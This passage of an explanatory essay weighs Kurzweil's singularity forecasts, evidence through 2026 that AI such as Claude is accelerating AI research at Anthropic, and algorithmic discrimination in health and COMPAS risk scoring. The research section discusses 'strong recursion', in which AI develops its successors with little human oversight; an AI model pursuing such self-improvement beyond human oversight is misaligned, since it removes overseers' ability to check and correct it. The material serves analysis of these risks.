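
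### A merger instead of a takeover

Kurzweil and Good both forecast machines that improve their own designs. Good expected these machines to start an intelligence explosion, but Kurzweil uses them to explain how progress can keep accelerating along its existing curve, with no sudden upturn when machines take over the work. Critics had told him that progress could not keep accelerating because it would become too fast for people to follow. He replied that machines would by then be doing more and more of the thinking, so human speed would no longer be a limit.

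Kurzweil also expects people to merge with the machines. In the 2005 book, he predicts that billions of microscopic robots in the brain's capillaries will communicate with its neurons and extend its intelligence. In the 2024 book, he predicts that people will begin connecting the upper layers of the neocortex to computers in the cloud in the 2030s. He now defines the singularity by this merger and describes AI as an extension of people rather than a competitor. Bostrom's problem of a separate machine with its own goals would then be less pressing, though Kurzweil accepts that advanced technology could threaten human survival.

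Besides cheap computing, the merger requires surgeons and engineers to develop safe connections to the brain, and people to want them. Kurzweil's timetable puts human-level AI some years before those connections, and his law doesn't rule out Good's feedback starting in between. It is also unclear how much of a person would remain after the merger. Kurzweil expects the artificial part of a mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and eventually to predominate. He still calls the result human because it descends from human civilization, but that is a view about identity, which trends in computing cannot support.

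### Knees and ceilings

In 2005, Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that exponential curves have no knees. The point where such a curve seems to turn upward depends on where the graph ends. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, the curve seems to turn upward around year 7 on a graph that ends in year 10. On a graph that ends in year 20, it seems to turn around year 17, and year 10 lies on the part that looks flat.

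Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, conceded that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere but argued that its effects differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. A later eightfold increase, from 10 million to 80 million, changed the world. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that the knee of the curve, where growth seems to take off, depends on how growth affects society. A forecaster then needs to know how much computing power would transform human life, and Kurzweil's threshold of a billion times the power of all human brains is a guess.

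Kurzweil illustrated sudden growth with a lake where lily pads cover less than 1 percent of the surface. The owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later the pads have covered the whole lake and killed the fish. The story also shows that such growth can reach a limit, since the pads stop spreading once they cover the lake.

The physicist Theodore Modis argued that Kurzweil had mistaken this kind of limited growth, which follows a logistic curve, for exponential growth. The two are nearly identical at first. Suppose one quantity doubles every year without limit, while another starts at almost the same rate but has a ceiling of 1,000. After t years, the limited quantity is 1,000/(1 + 999·2^−t).

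| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

In year 5 the two curves differ by 3 percent, which a small measurement error could hide. By year 20, the exponential forecast is too high by a factor of a thousand. Early data also cannot show how high the ceiling is, since a ceiling of one million would give 32.0 in year 5.

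In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil already treated each computing technology as an S-curve, with growth that eventually levels off. He claims that growth across the whole series is exponential because new technologies replace old ones, which by his count has happened at least four times. That is real evidence, but it does not guarantee that it will happen again. Growth stays exponential only if each new technology arrives in time and can improve performance enough. If each technology multiplies performance by 1,000 but takes twice as long as the one before, growth slows even though no technology fails. Kurzweil accepted in 2006 that anyone extending such a trend must check that technologies exist to support it. His law of accelerating returns therefore depends on engineering forecasts, and it is hard to see how he can also treat it as proof that the singularity is inevitable, as *Machines of Loving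 Grace* reports he does.

Bess, in *Appendix L*, an addition to a book on human enhancement, objected that exponential growth is unsustainable and that Kurzweil's figures, taken literally, soon become absurd. Kurzweil had written that the world would make twenty years of progress, at the rate of the year 2000, in fourteen years, and then twenty more in seven. If each further step took half as long as the last, progress would become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil says he assumes that the rate doubles every decade, so the steps would take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These shorten more slowly, and progress would not become infinite on any date. The bigger difficulty is that a "year of progress" has no unit. People can count computations per dollar, but to measure technology in general, Kurzweil had to count important events.

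### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" covers events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line. The gap between events shrinks from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

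The biologist PZ Myers complained that Kurzweil had picked many of the early events arbitrarily. Kurzweil responded by combining fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", and showing that they followed the same trend. Modis had grouped the events on such lists into 28 milestones and found a similar result.

The fifteen lists make it unlikely that Kurzweil's personal choices produced the line, but their compilers could share a bias, since all of them lived recently and knew far more about recent centuries than about the Stone Age. The chart's axes also tend to produce a straight line. If somebody picks any event from a million years ago, one from 100,000, one from 10,000, one from 1,000 and one from 100, the gaps are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years, and the chart shows a perfect line. Modis himself later criticised the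 forecast. In 2021 he wrote that the exponential trend implied five new milestones comparable to DNA or the transistor over the previous twenty years, and that he had seen none.

The journalist Kevin Drum noticed in 2005 that the chart stopped about thirty years before the present. When he extended the line to the present, it implied that major inventions should already be arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, explained this result in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. The horizontal axis measures time before the present, so the line always runs towards zero at the moment someone draws it. Benjamin Franklin could have made the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

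Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a forecaster may extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear, and that his chart, "Countdown to Singularity", was meant only to show that change had accelerated. He is right about the mathematics, but this means that forecasters cannot use the chart to predict when the singularity will come, so the case for 2045 has to rest on computing.

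### His record

Kurzweil's forecasts of computing cost have done fairly well, though the available assessment is his own. In the 2024 book he calculated that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. At the 2005 rate of one doubling a year, the gain by 2023, the last year on his chart, would have been about 262,000 times, or some 23 times larger. The delay is modest, since computing would make up the difference in six years at the present rate. But his double exponential required the doubling time to keep getting shorter, and it has grown longer since 2001.

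Kurzweil's forecasts about products and daily life have a weaker record. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he predicted that by 2009 computers would "disappear" and that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina, but in 2009 people still looked at screens on desks and phones. In 2005 he predicted that drugs that let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight would arrive in five to ten years, but none had by 2015. He did better with his forecast that computers would read and understand documents on their own during the 2010s, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. Language models do something close to this, and they arrived only slightly late, if at all, depending on what counts as understanding.

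A forecast of computing costs can follow decades of price data, while a forecast about contact lenses also depends on whether they are safe and whether anyone wants to wear them. The merger Kurzweil expects by 2045 is much more like the contact lenses, so his success in forecasting computing costs gives it little support. Human-level AI by 2029 is somewhere in between, because it depends heavily on computing power but also on what people learn to do with it.

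### The comparison with religion

Some critics see the forecast as religion in technical language. The journalist Alex Beam called it "a Buck Rogers vision of the hypothetical Christian Rapture", and the philosopher John Gray wrote that it echoes myths in which a world-transforming event interrupts history. The Technium compares it to the Rapture, in which believers become immortal without dying and gain repaired bodies and wiser minds. In Kurzweil's version, people need only survive until the singularity, when technology can repair their bodies indefinitely. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* makes the same criticism of Bostrom and others, arguing that their reasoning "begins in rationalism" and "ends in faith".

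Kurzweil's books somewhat support the comparison. One is subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, and he has described the final stage of evolution as the universe waking up. He was twelve in 1960, so he would be about 97 in 2045 and probably wouldn't live to see a singularity that came much later.

This may help explain why Kurzweil believes in the singularity and why others find it attractive, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. His hopes are a reason to look closely at the steps that relied on his own judgement, especially his choice of a threshold a billion times the power of all human brains, which determines the date.

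## Does the evidence to 2026 point to runaway growth?

Kurzweil's price curves would look much the same whether or not AI contributed to AI research, so evidence for an intelligence explosion has to come from the research itself. That evidence might show only that AI progress has become faster, or it might show that progress sustains itself, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. Even self-sustaining progress inside AI companies might not change the wider economy's growth much. By November 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI had sped up research at one company, Anthropic. A rough calculation from September suggested that AI's contribution to AI research was still too weak to make progress self-sustaining, and the wider economy showed few signs of runaway growth.

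### The returns to research

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought argued that an intelligence explosion could happen through software alone. If AI could do all the work of AI researchers, better algorithms would let existing chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms, even if nobody built another chip. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so the outcome depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

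Eth and Davidson summarise this in one number, r, the returns to research. It is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Efficiency doubles when developers need only half as much computing power to reach the same capability. By this definition, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double efficiency once, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Meanwhile the workforce has doubled, because the same chips now run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling therefore takes

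2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

Growth gradually slows if r is below the threshold of 1. In the earlier equation dI/dt = aI^p, the exponent p equals 2 − 1/r, so any r above 1 leads to a mathematical singularity (after about nine years for r = 1.2).

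Over a short period, the starting speed can matter more than r. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. If the first doubling took a month instead of a year, all ten would take about six months at r = 1.2 and two years at r = 0.8. Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore modelled the initial speed-up separately from r in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* With a central estimate of about 1.2 for r, they gave about a 60 percent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

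Nobody can yet measure r for fully automated research, so all the estimates come from research by people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, earlier estimated r at about 1.4 for image-recognition software. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) divided the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assumed both triple every year, which gives r = 1, the threshold. But the estimates of software progress they collected range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If effort still triples, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1, so past data don't settle whether automated research would accelerate or slow down.

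### Do ideas get harder to find?

The usual evidence for diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They also found that steady progress in farming and medicine required ever more research.

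This is strong evidence against progress accelerating with a fixed number of researchers. But an automated workforce would not be fixed, and ideas can get harder to find while r stays well above 1. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which puts r for chips at around 5. If each doubling of density had doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply. For the economy as a whole, the same economists' figures imply an r of only about a third. The argument from diminishing returns is therefore stronger against runaway economic growth than against an explosion in software.

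In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He also argues that diminishing returns and physical limits constrain growth, and that one slow step can hold up a whole process. Finally, he notes that huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in what a program can do, for example in chess. Thorstad concludes that defenders of the singularity hypothesis, including Chalmers and Bostrom, rely on assumptions about growth that they have not adequately supported. His arguments do not prove that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

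The point about steady gains also applies to language models. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each time developers multiply the computing power used in training by a given factor, the score rises by roughly the same number of points. Whether that counts as slow growth depends on the choice of scale. The feedback loop depends on how much research a model can contribute. If each extra point raises that contribution by a constant percentage, linear growth in the index means exponential growth in research capacity.

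Thorstad's complaint was reasonable when he published it in 2024, since hardly anyone had measured how much AI contributed to AI research. Later data partly address it, but they cover a short period and provide little evidence about whether acceleration could last.

### Experiments and weak links

The table above assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, but they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of models, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If AI companies added a million AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, many of the new researchers might have to wait for chips to become available.

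Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, considered a formula in which research output depends on labour to the power of one third and computing power to the power of two thirds. Doubling labour alone raises output by only 26 percent. This divides the effective value of r by three, so even an r of 2.1 would fall to 0.7, well below the threshold. But the formula is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to estimate how far labour can replace experimental computing power was inconclusive. AI companies could measure this by giving teams randomly chosen budgets of researchers and chips, but the experiment would be expensive.

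Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Efficiency gains can also shorten the months it takes to train a large model from scratch. When efficiency doubles, a company can use the gain to train an equally capable model in half the time or a better one in the same time, but not both. Training time would therefore slow an explosion without necessarily preventing it.

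Many algorithmic advances seem to help mainly at large scale, which is a less obvious obstacle to runaway growth. In an extreme version, an algorithm has a quality A, training uses computing power T, and capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T stays at 100 and A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If AI researchers then raise A to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 until somebody builds more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful explanation for the pattern, which is that companies have been expanding their computing power for years and so have had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without more of it.

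The economist Charles Jones, who co-wrote "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", calls the slowest parts of a process weak links. Suppose that running a system requires two computations, each using one unit of computing power. If AI cuts one to a tenth, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1, so the system becomes 1.8 times as efficient. If AI eliminates it, the total is still 1, and efficiency has only doubled. Growth then stops after a burst unless AI also improves the other computation. Some parts are also close to their limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast.

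The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that, as Anthropic's model Claude wrote more code, the time people needed to review it became the main constraint. But companies can direct more AI effort at the slowest step, and AI may come to do much of the code review too. The weak-link argument is more persuasive for work that is hard to check, such as deciding which of fifty promising ideas deserves a month of computing time.

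### How much of the research AI does

One common measure of progress, published by the nonprofit METR, is a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's revised figures for 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post attributed much of this to developers spending more on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It predicted that growth would slow once such training took up a sizeable share of their spending. Faster growth in the time horizon is therefore not in itself evidence that AI is improving AI.

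The measure has also reached its ceiling. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, includes METR's finding that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR's tests therefore could not have detected explosive growth in horizons beyond that point.

Evidence from inside the companies is more direct. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August.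 More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that Anthropic acknowledged that having AI judge AI's work is risky and that no standard method exists.

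Even a perfectly accurate rating would not measure how much faster research had become. If the tasks that Claude now leads once took 26 percent of everyone's time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The steep rise may also exaggerate the change, since a small improvement could move many similar tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once. The index does show that in August people were handing over whole tasks that they had directed more closely in February.

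Employees' estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that its automated research posed little risk, it criticised the staff survey for its small sample and question framing. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took about 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

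### A year at twice the speed

The best evidence that AI has accelerated AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave METR about eleven weeks of access to internal test scores, training data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

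METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It also considered a surge in hiring, new data and a single research breakthrough. Luisa Rodriguez explained in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that any of these might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On those central figures, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7.

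A doubling in the pace of overall progress may also understate how much software progress sped up. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the industry's training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year and its software efficiency by a factor of about three. If Anthropic's earlier progress had the same mix of compute and software growth, and its training compute kept growing at the same rate, software progress would have had to become about three times as fast to double the overall pace. But Anthropic's mix may differ, and the result is sensitive to it.

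The 80 percent estimate is very uncertain, and outsiders cannot check it properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quoted Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. This disagreement makes it less likely that METR simply repeated the company's account.

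Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) listed further reservations from METR. The index relies on tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. METR added that the estimate could be too low if further automation speeds up research again.

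The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The commentator Zvi conceded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. He found the acceleration much clearer once METR included the internal models. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September technical report for Claude Opus 5.5, and later 1.7 times in its report for Claude Haiku 5.5. The successive estimates may mean that AI's contribution is growing, but all fall within METR's confidence interval, so they could also describe the same speed-up measured with different data.

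In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model rated their own productivity much higher, on average at about twelve times what it would have been without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, weak links could explain the gap between twelve and two. If AI made 45 percent of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company as a whole would work only 1.7 times as fast.

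Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning line at two years of progress in one year, if AI causes the speedup. In August the company said it did not believe its models had reached that line. But according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Anthropic told prospective investors shortly before METR's report that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it already had. METR's central estimate is a pace of 1.7 from AI alone, so the answer depends on whether that is close enough to 2. Crossing the line would not show that the progress could sustain itself, because the line measures only speed.

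### Is the loop strong enough?

Dean Ball, who wrote *Iron Makes Iron* and works at OpenAI, distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input into its own production, from strong recursion, in which AI develops its successors with little or no human oversight. Weak recursion is not new, since AI developers have long used AI to improve AI. METR found that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from people using AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

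A loop could sustain itself without full automation, and full automation would not guarantee that it did. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. Their condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

r × (extra research effort from better AI) × (better AI from more efficient software) > 1

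The simple model in the table assumes that the last two factors multiply to exactly 1, because each doubling of software efficiency doubles the automated workforce. People still do much of the work today, so the gain should be smaller. The paper estimates from past data that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch index. If r = 1, those points must roughly double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 percent.

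To estimate how close AI research was to a self-sustaining loop, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the earlier model gave engineers no boost, and for the later one they used an Anthropic survey in which staff reported a fourfold boost. That is an increase of about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by about half, which is not enough to sustain the loop. They also thought the survey figure was very likely too high, so they concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but appeared to be getting stronger.

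This result is sensitive to its inputs. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate in their collection, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, so the 9 percent from the survey would already exceed it. Smaller productivity gains move the result the other way. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, these come to 2 to 4 percent per point, and the loop would need to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

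The futurist Ramez Naam reached a similar figure in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026, estimating that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expected extremely rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. He disagrees with believers in an intelligence explosion about how strongly each improvement contributes to the next.

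METR's November finding doesn't directly test either estimate, because Anthropic's inputs were growing throughout. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments and AI agents also use compute. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If a company gets faster by buying far more AI labour, its progress could slow again when its budget stops growing. Critics quoted by Hyperdimensional said Anthropic's spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

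The shape of the curve is also ambiguous. Anthropic's scores rose along a fairly straight line until about October 2025, then along one about twice as steep. A straight line on the Epoch index already represents exponential growth in effective computing power, so the bend shows a shift to a higher exponential rate. A self-sustaining loop should keep making the line steeper without larger inputs. One bend could be the start of that, or a one-time gain from tools that had become good enough to use widely.

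METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Several forecasters nevertheless shortened their timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi considered it quite possible, though less than 50 percent likely, that a superintelligence able to automate all AI research would arrive in 2027. That forecast depends on the acceleration continuing, which a single year of data can't establish. But earlier forecasts of slower progress did badly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

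### From AI research to the economy

A self-sustaining loop in AI research would not necessarily cause runaway growth in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help to produce everything else. AI systems can practise optimising code because a computer can quickly test whether the new version runs faster. A nurse calming a frightened patient, or a manager deciding which factory to close, gets slower and less certain feedback. AI could therefore become extremely good at AI research, mathematics and programming while improving much less elsewhere. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) likewise questioned whether automating AI research would soon lead to general superintelligence, given how narrowly companies had focused on coding and AI research.

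The two kinds of capability may be hard to separate. A system built to improve benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn quickly from a few examples, which would help in almost any job. But people would still have to install the technology, change how they work and, in many industries, get a regulator's approval.

AI's economic effect has so far been small compared with its technical progress. A 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Such surveys can miss recent changes and benefits that go to customers, but thousands of executives would be unlikely to miss runaway growth. The blog Noahpinion argued in September that machines were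 already better than people at most mental tasks, yet the world looked much the same apart from a boom in data centres.

Economic growth could also strengthen the loop. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, and more chips make AI more capable. This is already happening at individual companies, though investors still provide much of the money. Such reinvestment could keep AI progress accelerating even if r were below 1, because the stock of chips would no longer be fixed. But it can go only as fast as people can build power stations, chip factories and data centres, and only while investors will pay for them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

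## How do automated decision systems discriminate?

Whether or not a technological singularity ever occurs, software already scores patients, defendants and job applicants. It can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, even if its inputs exclude race, sex and age. The software may reproduce past discrimination in its training data, accurately predict something other than what the decision should depend on, or make more mistakes about one group than another. Its decisions can also shape the data that people later use to check it.

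### Learning from biased records

A model that learns from past decisions reproduces the prejudice in them. Suppose a firm's managers have hired 30 percent of the men who applied and 20 percent of equally capable women. A model that predicts who gets hired will be most accurate if it rates the women lower. Testing it against the firm's records won't reveal a problem, because the records contain the same bias. Adding more such records only makes the model's estimate of the managers' preferences more precise. Anthony May, a Baltimore lawyer, gave a simpler example in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. If a company's executives all went to Ivy League colleges and played lacrosse, software that looks for similar people will favour lacrosse players.

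Removing race or sex from the data often fails to prevent discrimination, because other facts carry much of the same information. An address, for example, can predict a person's race fairly well. Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)* reprints a 2020 article by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus that describes this problem in parole decisions. A developer could leave out a prisoner's ethnicity and keep the number of previous offences, but that number partly reflects how police and prosecutors have treated people of that ethnicity. Most of the other data are biased in a similar way, so the developer must either keep biased data or discard nearly all of the data.

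### When spending stands in for illness

Records can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that the most expensive patients would be the sickest.

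The researchers had unusually good access to data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. They obtained the program's inputs and scores from 2013 to 2015, along with the patients' later health and costs. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 percent for the extra care and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

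The program didn't use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients cost $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested this was because poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work, some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. A more accurate forecast of costs would not have helped, because the difference in costs was real.

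To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the sample, so they were over-represented in the selected group even before the correction. An auditor who compared only selection rates might have concluded that the program favoured them.

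A real replacement would probably achieve less than the simulation, because the simulation used the patients' actual health and a working program has to predict it. When the researchers trained new models, the top 3 percent of patients was 14.1 percent Black if the model predicted total costs and 26.7 percent Black if it predicted chronic illness. The choice of what to predict nearly doubled the Black share, though every version could pass as a reasonable measure of need.

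The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Predicting a mixture of health and cost cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. This was a test on data, and patients had not yet received better care as a result. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer planned to build such a change into a future version. The problem went beyond one company. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used programs of this kind in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

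### The dispute over COMPAS

A system designed to predict the right thing can still make more mistakes about one group than another. The best-known dispute over such errors concerns COMPAS, a Northpointe program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same proportion of Black and white defendants with that rating reoffended.

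Both claims were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they had to conflict, using an equation that connects four quantities:

- the base rate p, the share of a group who reoffend;
- the precision PPV, the share of people flagged as high-risk who reoffend;
- the miss rate FNR, the share of reoffenders whom the system fails to flag;
- the false positive rate FPR, the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the system flags anyway.

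The equation is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If a fraction p of a group reoffends, the system correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each correct flag, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the fraction of flags that are correct. The false positive rate is the fraction of the group wrongly flagged divided by 1 − p, the fraction who don't reoffend.

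Suppose a system has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 3,000 people, but the base rate is 0.5 in one group and 0.4 in the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (65 percent) | 975 | 780 |
| All people flagged | 1,625 | 1,300 |
| People wrongly flagged | 650 | 520 |
| People who don't reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
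| False positive rate | 43 percent | 29 percent |

In both groups, 60 percent of the people the system flags go on to reoffend, as Northpointe would want. But a person in Group A who won't reoffend is one and a half times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in the other group. Group A has more reoffenders, so the system flags more people there. Since 40 percent of flags are wrong in either group, it also flags more people wrongly in Group A, and those mistakes fall on a smaller number of people who don't reoffend.

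If the developer lowered Group A's false positive rate to 29 percent and kept the precision at 0.6, the system would miss 57 percent of Group A's reoffenders instead of 35 percent. If the developer instead kept the two groups' miss rates equal, 69 percent of flagged people in Group A would reoffend, compared with 60 percent in Group B, so a judge would have to read the same label differently for the two groups. Precision and both error rates can all be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the system predicts perfectly.

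In the Broward County data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. Some critics said ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a higher cut-off. The equation isn't specific to software, so a judge who sorted defendants into high and low risk would face the same conflict.

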